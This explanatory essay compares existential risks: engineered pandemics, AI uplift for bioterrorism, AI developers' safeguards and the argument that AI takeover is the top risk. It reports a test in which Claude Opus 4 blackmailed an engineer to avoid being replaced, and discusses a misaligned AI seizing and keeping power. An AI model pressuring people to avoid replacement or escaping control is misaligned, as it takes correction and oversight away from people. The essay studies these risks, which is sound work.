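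The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then continued its weapons programme in secret until 1992. Its scientists made diseases more harmful and harder to treat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The programme shows that a treaty without inspections may not stop a determined government, and that governments may build weapons with no clear military use. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to make a biological weapon capable of ending humanity.

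### Three estimates

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in three ways.

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. The participants were probably more worried about such risks than most people, and nobody had tested their ability to forecast.

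Millett and Snyder-Beattie based their next estimate on laboratory accidents. An earlier risk assessment had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gave a pandemic risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary".

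The third estimate extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Casualties from terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people is x^(−a). For chemical and biological terrorism, a is about 0.5, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer, and one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year, and an attack that large has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the risk of extinction is about 1 in 7,000 per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 1 in 20,000.

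That extrapolation is very sensitive to a. If a were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the terrorism estimate would be almost 90 times lower. The calculation also treats every incident as a deadly attack, although only one of the 42 incidents killed anyone. Nothing in the formula is specific to biology, so it would give the same estimate for drone attacks with the same frequency and exponent. It therefore cannot support ranking pandemics above drones.

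To calculate cost-effectiveness, Millett and Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion over a century to bring every country's health system up to international standards. They assumed that this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but extinction risk by only 1%, since an attacker who wanted extinction would probably try to defeat medical defences. They counted 10^16 future years of life. The last column of the table gives Thorstad's recalculated results, discussed earlier, for all three methods.

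| Method | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life saved | Cost after Thorstad's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 2,000 (natural) to 1 in 50 (engineered) | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power law | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

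(Thorstad gives $1,000 as the upper figure for the survey, but he seems to have copied the risk of a natural pandemic as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. The table corrects this.)

The survey's estimate of extinction risk from engineered pandemics is 12,500 times the lowest estimate based on laboratory accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that the true risk could lie far outside this range. They still conclude that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times more cost-effective than preventing smaller biological attacks, where each year of life saved would cost $250,000 or more.

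That conclusion depends heavily on how much weight future generations get. Discounting future benefits by 5% a year raised the cost per year of healthy life to between $1,300 and $52,000 with the survey's figures, but to at least $190,000 with either of the other estimates. Rich countries usually consider up to $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. So people who care mainly about the near future would pay for the programme to prevent extinction only if they accepted an estimate close to the survey's.

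But the comparison leaves out pandemics that kill millions without threatening extinction. At the study's figures of 0.016% to 0.8% a year, research would cause between 0.016 and 0.8 pandemics in a century, and according to the risk assessment, an escaped influenza virus would kill an estimated 4 million to 80 million people. If the programme prevented a fifth of those deaths, and each death took away 50 years of life, it would save a year of life for roughly $390 to $390,000, before discounting. At the lower cost, the programme would be worth funding even if no pandemic could cause extinction.

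### The sceptics and their critics

James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, estimated the chance of an engineered pandemic causing extinction within a century by multiplying five probabilities:

- 1% that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible at all
- 10% that people become able to make it this century
- 20% that somebody makes it and releases it
- 10% that public health measures fail in every major country
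- 10% that medicine fails to produce an answer in time

The product is 1 in 500,000, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. Fodor warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously.

His main biological argument is that traits come with trade-offs, so making a pathogen deadlier may make it worse at spreading. He also doubts that an attacker could know a new pathogen would work without testing it on many people, which would be hard to hide. If about 7,000 survivors were enough to continue the species, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to cause extinction. As biotechnology spreads, many more people will use it to prevent disease than to cause it.

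Fodor also rejects the idea that a state might build such a weapon as a deterrent. A nuclear test proves that a bomb works without showing an enemy how to stop it, but a government that proved it had a new pathogen would help others prepare a defence. The Soviet programme partly counters this argument, because it went on for decades without a convincing plan for deterrence.

Multiplying several guesses can make almost any danger look tiny. If the five numbers were 10%, 50%, 20%, 50% and 50%, none of them absurd, the result would be 1 in 400. The later steps also depend on the earlier ones. Someone able to make an extinction-level pathogen would probably have thought about vaccines and quarantines, so the chance of those defences failing could be much higher than 10%. Fodor's calculation also covers only extinction, but a permanent collapse of civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe.

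Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that uncertainty should not reassure anyone. Someone who is 99% confident in Fodor's figure, but sees a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong and the true risk is 1%, should estimate the risk at about 1 in 10,000, fifty times his figure. This is a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates, but it applies equally to drones. Ranking pandemics above drones requires an argument about how the two weapons work.

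Fodor's estimate falls inside the range that Millett and Snyder-Beattie got from laboratory accidents. These cautious calculations differ greatly from the personal judgements of people who study existential risk. Turchin's guess of 1% for extinction by drones is thousands of times higher than Fodor's figure for pandemics, but this does not mean that drones are more dangerous, because the two men used very different standards.

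*Biorisk skepticism*, an entry in an effective altruist reference guide, recommends a blog series by Thorstad on exaggerated biological risks. Thorstad argues that people who claim a substantial risk of extinction need to provide detailed evidence, and that they have published very little of it. The usual reply is that a detailed account of how to cause extinction would be dangerous. That is a sensible reason not to publish one, but it means outsiders cannot check the claim. Donors then have to decide how far to trust experts who say they know more than they can publish, when other experts remain unconvinced.

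### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror bacteria". Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect one. The viruses and other microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might also be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

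If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, two of the strongest sceptical arguments apply less well to them. The trade-off between killing and spreading is weaker for an organism that can live outside its victims. People on an island or in a bunker could wait for an ordinary epidemic to end, but after an outbreak of mirror bacteria they might come out to find the bacteria still in the soil and their crops dying. Fodor puts the probability that an extinction-level organism is possible at 1%. Someone who accepted the warning might raise that to 10%, which would raise his total estimate to 1 in 50,000.

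*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* emphasises that the claim covers only one type of mirror bacterium. It does not cover mirror viruses, which are very unlikely to be a threat because they could not use the cells of ordinary living things. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists who gave the warning thought it was at least a decade away. No one can safely run the experiment that would show whether they are right.

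The risk from mirror life also depends less on malice. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had hoped to create mirror cells, out of curiosity or for use in medicine, before they looked closely at the danger. A laboratory with good intentions could therefore make one and lose control of it. But the work would take years and great expertise, which gives governments time to stop it. They would also lose little by banning it, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Such a ban should be much easier to agree on than a ban on drones, which armies already buy by the million.

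## Does AI make bioterrorism more likely?

AI could make biological attacks more dangerous in two ways. It could make attacks more frequent by helping more people, including novices, make known pathogens, and it could make the worst attack worse by helping experts create something more dangerous than any existing disease. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what they get from other tools, such as a search engine.

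Most published studies measure how much AI helps novices, but how much it helps experts matters more for extinction risk. The risk of extinction from biological attacks is roughly the number of attacks multiplied by the chance that any one of them kills everyone. If novices can only copy known pathogens, and no known pathogen could kill everyone, then five times as many novice attacks would kill many more people without raising the risk of extinction. A team of experts that made a worse pathogen could create some chance that an attack kills everyone.

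The two effects can also combine, because a novice with AI help might copy a pathogen that a government team designed but never meant to use.

### Troubleshooting tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio released with other researchers in 2025, measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Scientists usually learn this skill in the lab instead of from textbooks. Three dozen leading experts scored an average of 22% on parts of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest AI models scored between 55% and 61%. The experts' score looks low partly because a correct answer requires picking out every true statement from a list. They also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask a colleague.

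A high score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a novice could use it. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Developers also do not always run the whole test; Beam's developers left out 172 of the 279 questions because those questions require images.

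*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use that knowledge in computer-based tasks. Participants worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each of them usually did one task under one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

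On many tasks the AI models did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were often using them poorly. Novices with AI scored only 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The gap between novices with AI and AI alone could shrink as people get used to the tools, even if the models stopped improving. The study's groups were small, so its exact numbers are uncertain, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

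### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The participants attempted tasks that model the main steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

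Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from moderately reducing the chance of success to more than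 doubling it.

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI thinks that even if AI made novices better at some tasks, they would still be far from building a weapon. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, she notes that someone with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. If AI made one step certain to succeed, the overall chance would still be only 1.6%, but if it raised the chance at every step to 80%, the overall chance would be 21%. Olvera's argument therefore holds as long as AI helps mainly with planning, but weakens quickly if AI also helps with lab work. It also assumes that a failed step can't be repeated, whereas participants in the trial could try again as often as they liked.

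Scientists at SecureBio doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. A second SecureBio team, working with the research organisation RAND, re-examined the trial's records to see why people had failed. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at one task in which participants first chose materials and later worked by hand. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly and only 12 finished, which suggested that most of them lacked manual skill. But according to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 people had used the right materials and method, so up to 41% of those who started correctly went on to succeed.

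Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI models on a problem that needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to today's models, which are more than a year newer, but it doesn't show how much better a novice would do with them. The 29 may have been the more careful participants. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

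### Plans that nobody carried out

A newer experiment tested planning instead of laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. In the biological part, 139 people with a little college biology each played a lone attacker who had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Forty-nine used an AI model from the start, and the other 90 used only the internet. The next day, 45 of those 90 revised their plans with the model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

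The researchers found no material uplift for biological attacks, only for radiological ones. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans, so there could still be a smaller benefit in biology. The experts judged the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of the biological cases, but they put the average chance that an AI-assisted plan would cause mass casualties at about 2.6%.

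These results suggest that good instruction does not easily turn into a workable plan. But the experts had to guess whether the plans would work, since nobody could safely try them. Amazon employees led the study and tested a model before its release, so a developer was assessing AI risk, and nobody independent has repeated the study. Every participant was a novice, so the study provides no evidence about skilled teams.

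### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic, which makes Claude, separately assesses whether its models could help people make known weapons and novel ones. A model at its CB-1 level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so this level mostly concerns how many people could attack. A model at CB-2 could do the work of experts whose scarcity Anthropic considers the main limit on developing novel weapons. The main concern at that level is how severe an attack could be.

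In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. These statements matter more for extinction risk than the trials with novices, because a well-resourced group could hire scientists and buy equipment. Aum Shinrikyo had both and still failed with biological weapons in the 1990s, and nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a model like Mythos 5 would have changed that.

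The threshold between the two levels has also changed. Under an earlier wording, which *CB Threat Models* summarises, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help a team with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that could greatly help a skilled team without replacing its best scientist might meet the old wording and not the new one. A model rated below CB-2 may therefore still be able to give that much help.

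Outsiders have confirmed little of this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the CB-2 judgement depends mostly on people finding that the model lacks good strategic judgement and original ideas. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in those tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The CB-1 judgement has somewhat more support. The Hindustan Times article reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria. Still, no published laboratory trial shows a novice making a known weapon with a 2026 model's help. Anthropic has commercial reasons to play down a danger that would delay a release, and perhaps also to play up its models' power, so we can't tell from its incentives which way its judgements might be wrong.

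Specialised design tools are a concern as well as general-purpose chatbots. These tools learn from biological data and suggest new molecules or genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI helped design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses do not infect people and may be useful in medicine. The work shows that AI can help experts produce a new, functioning virus, but designing one that could end humanity would be a very different problem. NTI's *Risky Business*, a survey of emerging technology, points to systems in which a language model operates these design tools. Such systems could give more scientists abilities that only a few specialists now have.

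### What forecasters expect

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028, and how AI test results would change that probability. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%.

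Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already did. The experts might not put the annual risk at 1.5% now, because they made that estimate while imagining that such a model was still years away. Some might decide that the test was easier than they had thought. The later laboratory trial also gives them a reason to think that test scores overstate how much AI helps novices.

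Two of the medians are also hard to reconcile. The experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on a test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which is surely much more alarming. The estimates are therefore best read as a belief that AI could raise the risk several times over, without giving weight to the difference between 1.25% and 1.5%.

A separate model in GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives similar results for lone attackers. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1% a year, which adds 12,000 expected deaths annually. These increases imply that an average epidemic in the model kills about 1.4 million people.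 That could meet Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe, but more than 99.9% of humanity would survive. GovAI's model relies partly on expert opinion, so its agreement with the forecasters is not fully independent evidence.

### Which defences work against whom?

The forecasters were fairly optimistic about prevention. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, their median estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two measures were both adopted, which would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. First, AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and make their safeguards harder to bypass. Second, the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. No government has tested the two measures against a real attacker with that kind of AI help.

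DNA screening can stop a novice from getting the materials for an attack, even if an AI model has given them perfect instructions. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, which is the main argument for a legal requirement that covers every supplier. Screening is also better at recognising known dangers than new designs, so it does more to reduce the frequency of attacks than to prevent the worst case.

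Model safeguards have had mixed results. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the safeguards on the 2025 models. Companies have since added stronger safeguards, but these depend on people running them properly. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse that lasted 11 months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the lapse probably mattered less than the number of chats suggests. One company's safeguards also don't prevent misuse of a capable model that another company has released for anyone to download and modify.

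Stricter filters also get in the way of people who develop vaccines. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. It still barred riskier subjects such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Deciding what to block can be hard. In a misuse report published in September, Anthropic described refusing to help an applicant, who may have been an ordinary scientist, with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic said such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous pathogen, according to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

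Most of these measures would do little to stop a government, which can train its own models and make its own materials. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis of nine layers of defence. The analysis concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. But deterrence does not work against an accidental leak or people who want everyone, including themselves, to die.

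Early detection, protective equipment and vaccines can help regardless of who released a pathogen or why. Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If health officials notice an outbreak ten doublings earlier, they face about a thousandth as many cases. Good masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, the epidemic shrinks when these measures cut transmission by more than half, but if each would infect five, the cut has to exceed 80%.

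The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to develop, which was a record, and AI could shorten the design stage more easily than testing and manufacturing. Protective equipment could give scientists time to make a vaccine and keep the people who run hospitals, farms and power stations at work in the meantime. This makes the equipment unusually important for preventing extinction, since humanity is more likely to recover from an attack that kills a large share of people if essential services keep running. However, someone has to buy and store enough of it before the emergency. A disease that spread through food, or persisted in soil as mirror bacteria might, would also require other defences.

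The *Silicon meets DNA* article reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### From 100,000 deaths to extinction

The evidence supports concern about mass-casualty attacks. AI models can now provide a great deal of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI do much better on computer-based tasks, and experts expect a several-fold rise in the chance of a deadly epidemic. The main doubt is how much AI helps people in a real laboratory. The one large trial found at most a small effect on completed work, but it used models that are now outdated.

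None of these studies estimates the chance of extinction. The forecasters considered epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and Grey and Segerie give engineered pandemics as an example of a catastrophe that would allow eventual recovery. Estimating the chance of extinction therefore requires an assumption about how often such an epidemic would cause it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one global pandemic in 10,000 would. At an annual epidemic risk of 1.5%, that gives about a 1 in 6,700 chance of an existential catastrophe in a century, compared with 1 in 33,000 at the baseline of 0.3%. If AI enabled skilled teams to make pathogens so dangerous that one epidemic in 100 caused an existential catastrophe, the risk would be about 1.5% a century.

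Someone can therefore accept that AI has made a deadly epidemic five times as likely and still agree with Fodor that extinction is very improbable. The much larger increase would have to come from AI helping experts, and the published evidence on such help is mainly a company's judgement about its own models, based on tests with a few specialists.

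## Why does an expected singularity put AI itself first?

Many longtermists rank AI above engineered pandemics because they expect it both to be a risk itself and to change every other risk. They expect a singularity, also called an intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI leads to a very rapid rise in capability that transforms the world. They argue that AI may soon exceed human ability, and that this transition could determine who or what shapes the future. A misaligned system could then take control and never lose it, while an aligned system, one that did what people intended, could protect humanity from pandemics and wars.

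### AI that improves AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

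The philosopher David Chalmers, who examined the argument in 2010, thought it depended largely on whether a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last, AI becomes a hundred times as capable after 49 generations. If each gain is only half as large as the one before, capability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

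AI companies already use AI to write much of their software. Qureshi (2026) reports in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that Anthropic built a product called Cowork in under two weeks by having its own coding tool write most of the code. But Cowork is ordinary software, and improving an AI model also requires judgement about which experiments to run.

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd describes what a complete feedback loop might look like. Fewer than 10,000 people do research on the most advanced AI. If models could do the work of a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of them. Todd cites an estimate by Tom Davidson that this would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly ten. Better algorithms now let the same chips run about three times as many AI workers each year.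 Three years of that progress would turn 10 million AI workers into 270 million, and doubling the number of chips would make it 540 million. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a similar acceleration, in which automated research produces a decade of progress in a year, too fast for humans to control.

### Losing control for good

A very capable AI system could be dangerous without being hostile to people. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) summarises Bostrom's reasons. Intelligence does not by itself produce good goals, and it is easier to program a machine to count the digits of pi than to help humanity flourish. Nearly any goal is also easier to reach with more resources, so a system might seek power that nobody meant it to have. It could cover the Earth with mines and power plants, making the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

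Present AI systems have shown some evidence of unwanted behaviour. In a test at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that an engineer was having an affair. Todd reports that it blackmailed the engineer in 90% of cases. The situation was artificial, and researchers still debate why the model behaved as it did. The test suggests that training against harmful behaviour can fail, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI system could take over a country.

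Ord has become less sure of the scenario he emphasised in *The Precipice*. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that had learned to beat an opponent but had learned nothing about human values. *The Precipice Revisited* points out that language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. They also need not be agents, meaning systems that act on their own to achieve a goal, but companies are working hard to turn them into agents because agents are worth more money. Ord sees the remaining problem as getting the systems to act on what they have learned about human values.

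Unlike a human dictator, an AI system could copy itself, and with good enough robots it could maintain its own computers and power stations. It might also have no serious rivals. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI research suddenly became ten times faster, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of progress at the old speed. A system that far ahead might be able to stop anyone from building a competitor. But nobody has seen an AI system hold power, so the claim that one could hold it forever rests on reasoning alone.

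### State risks and step risks

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk to humanity. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates with time. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029, and calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be most dangerous around the time it first arrived. After that, either it would already have caused a catastrophe or it could help prevent others.

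People who want to reduce state risks have a reason to hurry, but a delay might make a step safer. McAleese compares the two effects. He guesses that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if created in 2022, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he puts the combined state risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. On these figures, waiting a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

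But waiting would also leave time for other dangerous technologies to arrive first. McAleese calculates that engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies together carry a risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's figure for AI. Rushing would leave less time for safety research, so he does not recommend it. He would prefer to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

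Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turns this trade-off into an equation. Let h be the annual extinction risk from everything other than AI, and suppose that the risk of deploying superintelligence falls at a rate g each year. The best time to deploy it is when that risk has fallen to

h ÷ (g + h).

If g is 10% and h is 0.1%, delay stops reducing total risk once AI risk has fallen to about 1%. At that point, another year's delay would remove about 0.1 percentage points of AI risk and add about as much from other sources. Starting from an AI risk of 10%, humanity would have to wait about 23 years to reach that point.

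An individual government might not wait that long. If it saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction, then under the same equation it would be better off deploying superintelligence once the risk of doing so had fallen to 9%, after only about a year. Binder concludes that a new safety technique could increase the danger to humanity if it made deployment attractive to a threatened government before deployment was sensible for everyone else.

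The calculation changes again if only people alive today count. Bostrom (2026) considers only them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaving future generations for later work. He compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could end ageing and raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. When he allows for safety research, the best choice in his model is usually to delay, though rarely by more than a few years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent.

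### The ranking in numbers

Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century and a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics do. If these estimates are right and the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 9/10 × 29/30, or 87%. Halving the AI risk raises this to 91.8%, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. Halving the pandemic risk raises it to 88.5%, a gain of 1.5 points. Halving the AI risk therefore improves the chance of avoiding both by about three times as much.

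This sum includes AI only as a danger. Suppose instead that superintelligence arrives in ten years and, if it is aligned, ends every other risk. If the pandemic risk is spread evenly over the century, only a tenth of it, or 1 in 300, falls before superintelligence arrives. Work to prevent pandemics in the other ninety years would achieve nothing, because AI would already have removed the danger or caused a catastrophe. Halving the AI risk would then be worth 33 times as much as halving the pandemic risk.

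| Assumption | Pandemic risk that matters | Gain from halving AI risk | Gain from halving pandemic risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not affect other risks | 1 in 30 | 4.8 points | 1.5 points | 3.2 |
| AI ends other risks after 30 years; pandemic risk is even | 1 in 100 | 5.0 points | 0.45 points | 11 |
| AI ends other risks after 10 years; pandemic risk is even | 1 in 300 | 5.0 points | 0.15 points | 33 |
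| AI ends other risks after 10 years; all the pandemic risk comes before then | 1 in 30 | 4.8 points | 1.5 points | 3.2 |

The last two rows differ only in when the pandemic risk occurs. An even spread suits a danger that stays at the same level from year to year. But AI may help people create new pathogens before it helps anyone stop them, and then most of the century's pandemic risk could fall in the next decade. In that case, expecting a singularity would no longer make pandemics less important relative to AI.

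Cutting Ord's 1 in 30 to 1 in 300 may also count the same effect twice. His estimate is for the century as he expects it to go, including the possibility that powerful AI arrives, so he may already have lowered it because AI might prevent later pandemics. The ratio of 33 is safe to use only with an estimate of pandemic risk in a world without superintelligence.

### When money does more against pandemics

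The comparison so far assumes that halving either risk takes the same effort. Suppose instead that a billion dollars would halve the pandemic risk but cut the AI risk by only a tenth (both figures are invented). Under the first row's assumptions, spending the money on pandemics adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of survival and spending it on AI adds just under 1, so pandemics come first. They come first whenever the share of pandemic risk the money would remove is more than 3.2 times the share of AI risk it would remove. Under the third row's assumptions, it would have to be more than 33 times as large.

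Pandemics may well be an easier problem than AI. Todd calls them unusually solvable, partly because clean air and protective equipment work against so many diseases. Nobody has comparable measures that would reliably control a superintelligence. McAleese guesses that research lowers the AI risk by one percentage point a year, which implies that bringing it close to zero would take fifty years.

Competition could make AI risk even harder to reduce. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger may not slow a race. In a simplified version of his argument, winning without a disaster is worth 100 to each of two rivals, and losing is worth nothing. Whoever goes first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that does harm D to each of them. Going first is then worth 80 − 0.2D to each rival, while letting the other go first is worth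 −0.2D. The difference is 80 however large D is, because a disaster does a rival the same harm whoever causes it.

This result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If each side would hold back as long as the other did, each would compare 80 − 0.2D with zero, and restraint would be better if D exceeded 400. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable for a similar reason. His own model starts with the race already under way, and he doubts that smaller disasters would stop it. Ord is more hopeful that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence, because he expects the danger to become visible in systems that already exist. A donor who agrees with Ord has more reason to fund work on AI than one who agrees with Tan, though Tan also proposes remedies, such as making developers liable for disasters and sharing the winner's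 gains.

### An enemy that can keep trying

Drones or a disease would probably leave some survivors in remote places. A terrorist who released a pathogen would probably be unable to find them, and might be dead too. A misaligned AI system could use pathogens, drones and any other weapon, and it could continue after the first attack. If a disease killed 99.99% of people, 800,000 would remain. An adversary that found half of the remaining survivors each year would reach the last one within twenty years.

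*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND researchers in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers judged extinction by AI possible but extremely difficult, and thought pandemics a more serious route than nuclear war or climate change. Even a full nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone, because people live in too many places. An extremely lethal disease could come close, but isolated communities might survive. The researchers took deliberate overheating of the planet more seriously than ordinary climate change, because in the worst case it could leave nowhere habitable.

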